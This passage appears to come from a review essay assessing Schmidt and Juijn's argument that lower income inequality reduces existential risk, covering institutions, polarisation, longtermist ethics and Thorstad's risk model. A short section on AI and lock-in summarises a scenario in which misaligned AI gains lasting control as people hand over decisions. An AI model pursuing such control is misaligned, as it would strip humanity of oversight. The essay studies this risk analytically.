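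Schmidt and Juijn could reply that the studies they cite mostly measure income and still find worse institutions where inequality is higher. But countries with unequal incomes may also have more people whose wealth gives them political power, and that power may cause the harm. If so, raising the pay of the bottom 40% would lower the Gini coefficient without reducing the political influence of the rich. The argument about trust may also depend partly on wealth. Participants in a roundtable described in King's College London's *Wealth inequality risks triggering societal collapse within next decade, report finds* thought that failing to tax wealth leaves the British government too little revenue for good public services, which lowers trust in politics. This is expert judgement about one country.

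How far the rich capture institutions may also depend on how easily money buys influence. Sweden has fairly equal incomes, very concentrated wealth and well-regarded institutions, so great fortunes don't always ruin a government. But if so, rules on lobbying and campaign finance might protect institutions at least as well as more equal incomes would.

Relying on donors has its own drawbacks. Cremer and Kemp argue that the dominant approach to studying existential risk is undemocratic, partly because it fits the interests of elites who add to the risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer describes disputes before publication about whether their criticism would cost them and their institutions funding. Dependence on donors may make some criticisms harder to voice, even if the donors' money does good.

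Schmidt and Juijn have two replies to the point about patience. Turning patience into policy would take steady, coordinated influence over many years, whereas lobbyists mostly seize short-lived opportunities. And someone who waits twenty years for a good return on an investment may not care about people living in twenty thousand years. The second reply is stronger because it holds however well the rich coordinate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, which is that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to invest in preventing it. With impatience ρ and an annual extinction risk δ, a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−(ρ+δ)t). Wealth doesn't remove δ, so even a perfectly patient rich person who expects a 1% risk every year gives a benefit in a hundred years only 37% of its full weight.

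Democracies may not handle the very long term well either. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, use John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose society's basic rules without knowing what position they will occupy. They argue that such people would care greatly about existential risk and would have reason not to insist on democracy, because it is doubtful that democracy always minimises this risk. But that doubt doesn't make rule by the rich any safer. Schmidt and Juijn point out that if voters and courts lose the power to check an elite, that power may be hard to regain when the elite turns out to be short-sighted. Even someone with no strong view about which system plans better therefore has good reason not to gamble on an enlightened elite.

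### Polarisation and war

Schmidt and Juijn suggest that inequality makes conflict more likely by polarising politics. Conflict can lead to catastrophe by accident as well as on purpose, as the close calls of the Cold War showed.

Schmidt and Juijn cite a 2013 study in which Adam Bonica and colleagues found a correlation between income inequality in the United States and polarisation in the House of Representatives. The correlation was as high as 0.95, depending on the period.

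Both series rose for decades, so they could be this highly correlated even if they were unrelated. If a steady upward trend accounts for 95% of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated quantities, the correlation between them will be about 0.95. Something else, such as the decline of trade unions, might also have increased both inequality and polarisation. Or polarisation might have increased inequality, since a deadlocked Congress can't easily raise taxes or the minimum wage. The title of Bonica and colleagues' article, *Why hasn't democracy slowed rising inequality?*, suggests that they were interested in this possibility. Schmidt and Juijn accept that a confounder or reverse causation probably explains at least part of the correlation, and claim only that there is a non-negligible chance that inequality contributes to polarisation.

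Schmidt and Juijn cite Joan Esteban and Gerald Schneider, who found theoretical and empirical support for the idea that political and social polarisation makes violent conflict more likely, both within and between countries. But polarisation can mean different things. Research on violent conflict often looks at large groups with opposed identities or interests, such as ethnic or religious groups. When parties vote differently in a legislature, they may reflect such a divide or may just have become more disciplined. If polarisation deadlocks a government, it might even make it harder for that government to start a war.

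Inequality could also lead to international conflict more directly, by influencing elections. In a preliminary analysis, Zsolt Darvas and Konstantinos Efstathiou found that more unequal US states were more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2016, after controlling for income, race and education. Schmidt and Juijn think that populist leaders such as Trump and Jair Bolsonaro cooperate less with other countries and take more risks, but they give no data connecting such leaders to the chance of a nuclear war.

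The argument also applies much more to some countries than to others. The only OECD members with nuclear weapons are the United States, Britain, France and, as nearly everyone assumes, Israel. If inequality raises the risk of a catastrophic war, a one-point fall in the American Gini coefficient matters far more than the same fall in Portugal, a difference hidden by averaging over "a typical OECD country".

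### Norms and differential progress

Schmidt and Juijn also expect equality to change what people value. A country that keeps inequality low needs public support for solidarity, and its policies may strengthen that support. People used to sharing with fellow citizens might then care more about foreigners and future generations. In a very unequal country, competition and personal responsibility may become the dominant ideals, and leaders who share them may do better. As evidence, Schmidt and Juijn cite Wilkinson and Pickett's observation that more equal societies give more development aid and score better on the Global Peace Index.

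These are correlations again, and the direction of causation matters even more here. If solidarity produces equality, making incomes more equal by some other means won't necessarily produce solidarity. A stock-market crash, for example, can lower the Gini coefficient without making anyone more generous. Inferring concern for people in the distant future from aid budgets is also conjecture. Strong solidarity can extend only to compatriots, and some generous welfare states are strict about who may enter.

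Schmidt and Juijn take the idea of differential progress, that wisdom has to stay ahead of technology, from the researcher Brian Tomasik. Their example of the danger is AI that becomes able to improve itself before people know how to control it. Wisdom here includes working institutions, good values and an understanding of the dangers. Equality might help with the first two for the reasons already given, so this part of the argument adds no new evidence.

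In a note, Schmidt and Juijn make three more speculative suggestions about how inequality could affect understanding, which they present only as ideas worth further study. Unequal societies may leave more technology to lightly regulated markets, which reward speed. Countries that spend more on public goods may fund more safety research and social science, which markets undersupply. And a good safety net makes it less risky to choose a degree in the humanities or social sciences that leads to low pay. The first suggestion is especially uncertain because governments can be reckless too, and state programmes built the first nuclear weapons.

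### AI, wealth and lock-in

Changes in values matter most if they become permanent. MacAskill argues that the values a society ends up with depend partly on chance, so a small difference before they become permanent could have effects for thousands of years. Schmidt and Juijn mention the risk that an authoritarian government could use artificial general intelligence to stay in power, and the risk that the AI's own goals might be badly misaligned with what people want.

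If the AI's goals are misaligned, income inequality seems to have little to do with the outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* explains why control might pass to AI and stay there. Firms that keep slow human decision-makers lose out to firms that don't, so people hand over more and more decisions. Software can be copied at almost no cost, so one system may come to dominate the rest. And since AI improves faster than people do, people can't take control back. The AI's values are then locked in, however income was distributed. Equality could still help beforehand if it led to better regulation of AI, but that is the same argument about institutions.

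The connection is clearer in the authoritarian case, since unequal democracies may be more likely to turn authoritarian. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, published by the American teachers' union AFT, reports that economic inequality is now the key structural predictor of democratic erosion, ahead of a country's wealth, its growth or the age of its democracy. This doesn't show that inequality causes the erosion, but it at least concerns the outcome in question. The rest of the argument is conjecture, because the eroded democracy would need to have very advanced AI, and its rulers would need to be able to keep control of it. Some countries that might use AI this way are already authoritarian, and more equal incomes in the OECD would not change their governments.

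Elites might also lock in their position without overthrowing anything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revisits Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell argues that the need for labour probably slowed this process in the past, since capital loses value and labour gains value when there are too few workers to use all the capital. That limit disappears if AI and robots can do all the work.

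Trammell adds that AI might also prevent the interruptions, by making the world more stable or giving people more control over how their descendants use their inheritance. The people who were richest at the time of the change, or their heirs, would then end up owning nearly everything, and within that group the wealth would go to those who saved most and invested for the longest term. If one fortune grows one percentage point a year faster than another, the ratio between them rises more than a hundredfold in 500 years.

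This scenario assumes that people stay in control of AI, that property rights survive, and that voters can't or won't redistribute wealth. All three assumptions are open to doubt. Even today's concentration of wealth is controversial. According to Follett's *A Reality Check on the Inequality Panic* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that wealth is already more concentrated than in America's Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, and wants much higher taxes. Follett thinks such calls rest on a faulty premise about inequality.

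If Trammell is even roughly right, though, income inequality within countries is a poor measure of the danger. It mostly reflects wages, which would stop mattering once machines did the work. The long-run distribution would depend on who owned capital when that happened, and a government could lower its Gini coefficient for years through wage subsidies without changing who owned it. The argument about patience would also become stronger, because the most patient investors would end up owning almost everything and the future would depend heavily on what they cared about besides returns.

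Kemp distinguishes economic, political, military and informational power, and warns that extreme inequality in one tends to spread to the others. According to the Fairness Foundation, he also said that two countries hold 85% of the world's nuclear weapons and that three firms dominate AI. A country's income distribution doesn't measure these concentrations of power, and more equal wages wouldn't necessarily reduce them.

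Trammell's remedy is a steeply progressive global tax on capital, or at least on the income from it. This policy concerns wealth and needs international agreement, so the inequalities that Schmidt and Juijn set aside may well matter most for lock-in.

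## How much the argument should weigh, and how longtermists have responded

If lower income inequality slightly reduces existential risk, a utilitarian ought to favour it, other things equal. Schmidt and Juijn want to persuade non-utilitarians too, so they carry out what they call a "moral sensitivity analysis", changing one part of utilitarianism at a time and checking whether their conclusion still holds.

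### Egalitarians and people who value more than wellbeing

Distributive egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to have less than others. If they care mainly about inequality between compatriots, they have an extra reason to agree with Schmidt and Juijn. This is less clear for egalitarians who care just as much about global inequality, because low-skilled migration, for example, can reduce global inequality while increasing inequality within the receiving country.

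The figures behind the fifty-year case show how sharp this conflict can be. Suppose 250,000 people move to a rich country of 50 million, and their incomes rise from $2,000 to $20,000, about half the local average. At 0.3 points per doubling of income, each of them gains about one point of life satisfaction. Their total gain equals what the whole country would gain from a one-point fall in its Gini coefficient, yet their arrival raises the coefficient by about 0.03 points. A government that aimed only to lower its national Gini coefficient would therefore have a reason to keep them out. This doesn't refute a claim about what is better "other things equal", since migration changes who lives in the country.

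Schmidt and Juijn reply that all the distributive egalitarians they know of also care how much wellbeing there is, so large enough long-term gains would settle the matter for these egalitarians. That may be true, but their reply depends on the gains being large.

Other people value knowledge, beauty, freedom or health for their own sake. Schmidt and Juijn answer that several of these goods tend to go with equality in rich countries, though some of this evidence, such as that on mental health, now looks weaker. They also consider a "Nietzschean" who cares most about great operas, and observe that classical music seems, if anything, more common and better funded in egalitarian European countries. Their best answer is that extinction would end all human goods.

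But biodiversity is also on their list of goods, and wild species might do better without people. The answer about extinction also won't persuade someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness. A person might expect this because of how people treat animals, whose wellbeing Schmidt and Juijn leave out. They suggest in a note that if people don't know whether the future will be good, survival gives them time to find out. This should persuade someone who is unsure, but not a convinced pessimist.

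### People who reject the total view

Many philosophers reject the total view, on which extinction is so bad mainly because of all the happy people who would never live. On person-affecting views, for instance, creating a happy person is neither good nor bad.

Schmidt and Juijn have two replies. One is that these philosophers still have reason to make the future better for whoever will be alive. This is right, but it makes the argument depend more on trajectory change and lock-in, for which the article has the least evidence.

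Their other reply appeals to moral uncertainty. A reasonable person should give the total view some chance of being true, and there could be so many future people that even a small chance matters enormously. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite a cautious estimate by Greaves and MacAskill of 10¹⁴ expected future people, more than 10,000 for everyone alive today. For someone who gives the total view only a 1% chance, future people would still outweigh present people by more than 100 to 1. Critics call this reasoning fanatical because it lets tiny probabilities of huge benefits override everything else. The reply also depends on the expected future population being as large as Greaves and MacAskill estimate.

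A less controversial reply is that extinction would also kill everyone alive. Schmidt and Barrett report an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that most measures against extinction would pass rich countries' cost-benefit tests even if only present people counted. To make this argument for redistribution, one would need to know how much redistribution reduces the risk of extinction.

### Rights and high stakes

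Schmidt and Juijn offer non-consequentialists what they call the High Stakes Argument. Most non-consequentialists accept a duty to do good, limited by constraints such as other people's rights. The duty takes priority when no constraint applies, or when enough is at stake to override one. The long-term future raises the stakes enormously. Schmidt and Barrett support a similar argument about institutions by pointing to wars and natural disasters, during which people often accept measures they would otherwise reject.

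Many non-consequentialists don't need this argument, because they already object to economic inequality as a source of domination or unequal opportunity. Libertarians like Robert Nozick are harder to persuade, because they think redistributive taxation violates property rights. But Nozick left open whether rights may be overridden to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and Schmidt and Juijn suggest that even he might therefore accept their argument.

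That seems optimistic. Whether an act may override a right depends on how much the act does to prevent the catastrophe and on how bad the catastrophe would be. Seizing a boat to rescue drowning people is easy to justify, but it is much harder to justify taxing millions of people every year because a more trusted government might be slightly less likely to mishandle a pandemic. Multiplying that tiny reduction in risk by the value of the whole future could justify the tax, but it would also justify almost any other tax, which few libertarians would accept.

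Other non-consequentialists object for different reasons. Schmidt and Barrett mention views on which no number of small harms can outweigh one large harm. They also point out that few theorists think a government can become legitimate just by doing enough good. And if justice is about what people owe each other, it is hard to say how extinction would wrong people who never come to exist.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have rights, as "expected persons" who are sufficiently likely to exist, but that these rights are weaker than those of people alive now. On this view, when two interests are equally weighty, present people come first. A government that must choose between feeding people who are hungry now and preventing equally serious climate harm in two thousand years should feed the hungry. Floris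 concludes that strong longtermism is false but that the long-term future can still be one key priority.

Redistribution does better on this view than most longtermist policies, because it first benefits poor people alive today. A government that spends money on asteroid defence may have to explain to those people why it didn't spend the money on their needs.

### Counting mechanisms

Schmidt and Juijn write that several long-run mechanisms suggest equality would improve the future, and that only the effect through growth is uncertain. They conclude that longtermists should support lower inequality. But the number of mechanisms depends on how one divides them, since trust and elite capture could count as two or as one called "institutions". One large effect can also outweigh several small ones.

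Suppose that equality lowers the risk of extinction by 4 in a billion through all the other mechanisms, and that through growth it either raises or lowers the risk by 20 in a billion. If both directions are equally likely, growth makes no difference to the expected total. If there is a 60% chance that the effect through growth raises the risk, that effect adds 4 in a billion in expectation (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20), which cancels the benefit from the other mechanisms. An uncertain mechanism can be ignored only if it is small or evenly balanced. Recent models that mostly favour faster growth would help Schmidt and Juijn, but their conclusion would then depend on those models rather than on the count.

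This is related to what philosophers call cluelessness, a general worry about predicting the distant future. Even helping an old lady across the street can change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. Schmidt and Juijn adopt Hilary Greaves's answer that such possibilities cancel out, because for every story in which helping leads to disaster, there is an equally likely one in which not helping does.

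But in the same 2016 paper, *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes a harder case in which the evidence isn't symmetrical. There are specific reasons to expect one option to turn out better in the long run, other specific reasons to expect it to turn out worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Giving out malaria nets may be an example, because saving children's lives may change population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good for the future and that it is bad.

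Inequality looks more like the case of the malaria nets than that of the old lady. There is real reason to think equality would help by improving institutions, but also that it would do harm by speeding up growth, which has its own dangers, and possibly by reducing the number of large donors. In the example above, suppose we can say only that the chance of growth raising the risk is between 40% and 70%. The total effect of equality then lies between lowering the risk by 8 in a billion and raising it by 4 in a billion. Schmidt and Juijn accept that such probabilities may be imprecise. They could reasonably reply that governments still have to act on their best guess, but a guess this close to even gives only a weak reason to reduce inequality.

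### Thorstad's challenge

Small changes in extinction risk matter so much to longtermists because of the size of the future they protect. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high estimates of the risk undermine this reasoning. In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

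V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes this century and everything after it. The gain is therefore

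f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. In a more dangerous world there is more risk to remove, but the future is also worth less because later centuries are just as dangerous.

Schmidt and Juijn take the high estimates they cite as a sign that existential risk deserves attention. They add in a note that if the risk is low and roughly constant, reducing it further is worth even more, because humanity can expect a longer future. Thorstad's model gives the same result, and it also implies that reducing the risk is worth less when the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of this century's risk is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it is 20%.

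Reducing risk over many centuries, as Schmidt and Juijn might hope lasting good institutions would do, adds less value than one might expect. Removing all risk for N centuries gains only N times v, and cutting the risk in every future century by 10%, from 20% to 18%, gains just 0.56v. The gains are larger if later centuries are assumed to be much more valuable. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% and 49,950v when it is 0.2%.

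Many longtermists reply that humanity is living through a "time of perils". They argue that technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but that if people survive the next few centuries, they will learn to control it and the risk will become very low. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth on this view, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
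|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

The reply works only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day. The one who faces it for a weekend should do a great deal to survive, but the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

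Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon, since future technology will probably be even more destructive. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, but Thorstad thinks the time of perils requires a much bigger change than this would bring. If the government of a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone, safety would become at most twenty times as important to it. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting one body in charge of managing the risks.

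The same doubt applies to the hope that equality will produce solidarity and better institutions. But equality could do the most good by ending the dangerous period sooner. If the later risk is 0.1%, ending the period after four centuries instead of five adds about 82v, ten times as much as a 10% cut in this century's risk. There is no evidence, however, that a slightly lower Gini coefficient would end the period sooner.

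The time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is uncertain, because a 10% chance of the most favourable case in the table still gives an expected gain of 16v. In a forum thread, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, one participant points to a response by Carl Shulman and argues that a very large future population is not vanishingly unlikely. Another objects that no model shows how reducing near-term risk raises the chance of reaching lasting safety, and that preventing extinction in one year may only postpone it to the next.

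Schmidt and Barrett accept that people who care about the next millions of years arguably have to believe in the time of perils. They find concern for the next few thousand years easier to defend, since good institutions could improve lives over that period even if they did little to prevent extinction.

### Whether equality is a priority

Extinction is still important, because v is the value of a century of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad's model also lets readers ask how large an effect on extinction risk would have to be to matter.

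In a country of 50 million people, a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient directly adds 250,000 points of life satisfaction each year, or 12.5 million over fifty years. If the average life is about 5 points better than a life not worth living, a century of life for 8 billion people is worth 4 trillion points. If extinction risk stays the same from century to century, the long-run benefit exceeds the direct benefit only if the fall in inequality cuts this century's risk by more than about 3 parts in a million, relative to its current level. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, a relative cut of 2 parts in 100 million would be enough. Effects this small could be real without anyone being able to detect them, so the long-run benefit might be far larger than the direct one or practically nothing.

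Even a substantial benefit wouldn't make equality a priority. Schmidt and Juijn leave aside the comparison with work aimed directly at pandemics or AI. That comparison would need an estimate of how much risk each removes for the same money or political effort. A flat tax of 3% on disposable income, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, would lower a Gini coefficient of 33 to 32. If the average disposable income were $30,000, the tax would raise $45 billion a year in a country of 50 million. People would get most of this money back, but if administration and weaker incentives to work wasted only 2%, the loss would be $900 million a year, which the government could have spent on disease surveillance.

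A government can reduce inequality and also act on existential risks directly, and it may want to redistribute anyway for the sake of people alive now. *The Paradox of Doom* also recommends measures aimed directly at the risks, such as binding carbon prices, coordination on AI safety and weapons treaties. The choice is more pressing for a philanthropist with a fixed budget. Greaves and MacAskill have made the kind of estimate such a donor needs, though for asteroid monitoring rather than for reducing inequality. As a participant in the forum thread explains, they argue that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much long-term good as the same donation to a top global health charity does in the short term.

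The priority of reducing inequality also depends on how serious other risks are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for AI catastrophe are weak, work on poverty, health and climate becomes relatively more attractive. Reducing inequality would too, since its fifty-year benefits don't depend on AI. But its long-run benefits would shrink, because better institutions would have less risk to prevent.

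### Responses

The article seems to have received no full-length reply. The post about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many longtermists discuss their ideas, had no comments in a copy saved in December 2025. The lack of response doesn't mean that readers rejected the argument.

In *Is inequality neglected in EA?*, a forum user calls the paper "kind of neglected". The user leans towards thinking that effective altruists don't neglect inequality in general, but says that some treat it as secondary or even see concern about distribution as an obstacle to economic progress. The post also cites a survey of economists in which 90%, weighted by confidence, agreed that the growing share of income and wealth held by the richest people gives them significantly more political power. This supports the first step of the argument about elite capture, though the survey didn't cover existential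 risk.

Schmidt wrote much of the later discussion. In their section on equality, Schmidt and Barrett use the paper to answer Cowen's view that longtermists should care about growth and largely ignore inequality. They repeat its main mechanisms without new evidence, but add the complication that diminishing marginal utility also applies between generations. If future people will be richer, this is a reason to spend somewhat more on people alive now, so the principle that supports redistribution today can also count against sacrifices for the future.

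In *Egalitarianism across Generations*, Schmidt (2024) argues against the idea that unequal distributions are bad in themselves. If they were, it would be bad that thirteenth-century Inca peasants were worse off than people are now, and making people today worse off would be an improvement in one respect because it would narrow the gap. Egalitarians could count only inequality between people alive at the same time, but Schmidt thinks they have no good reason to treat time so differently from place. Once everyone who ever lives counts equally, the gap between two social groups in Japan, for example, hardly affects total inequality.

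Schmidt concludes that egalitarians should object to inequality because of its effects and because it leads to domination and other unequal relationships. Schmidt cites the article with Juijn as part of the case about effects. If Schmidt is right, global egalitarians lose one objection to that article, since inequality between countries would not be bad in itself. But the case against inequality would then depend more on the disputed evidence about its effects.

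In *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, Venkatesh (2025) makes a related argument about how an economy organises production. Venkatesh says longtermists have typically defended capitalism or said nothing about it, although markets give firms little reason to protect the distant future. People who don't yet exist can't pay a company to prevent extinction, and safety is a public good even among people alive today. More equal incomes wouldn't change firms' incentives to provide it.
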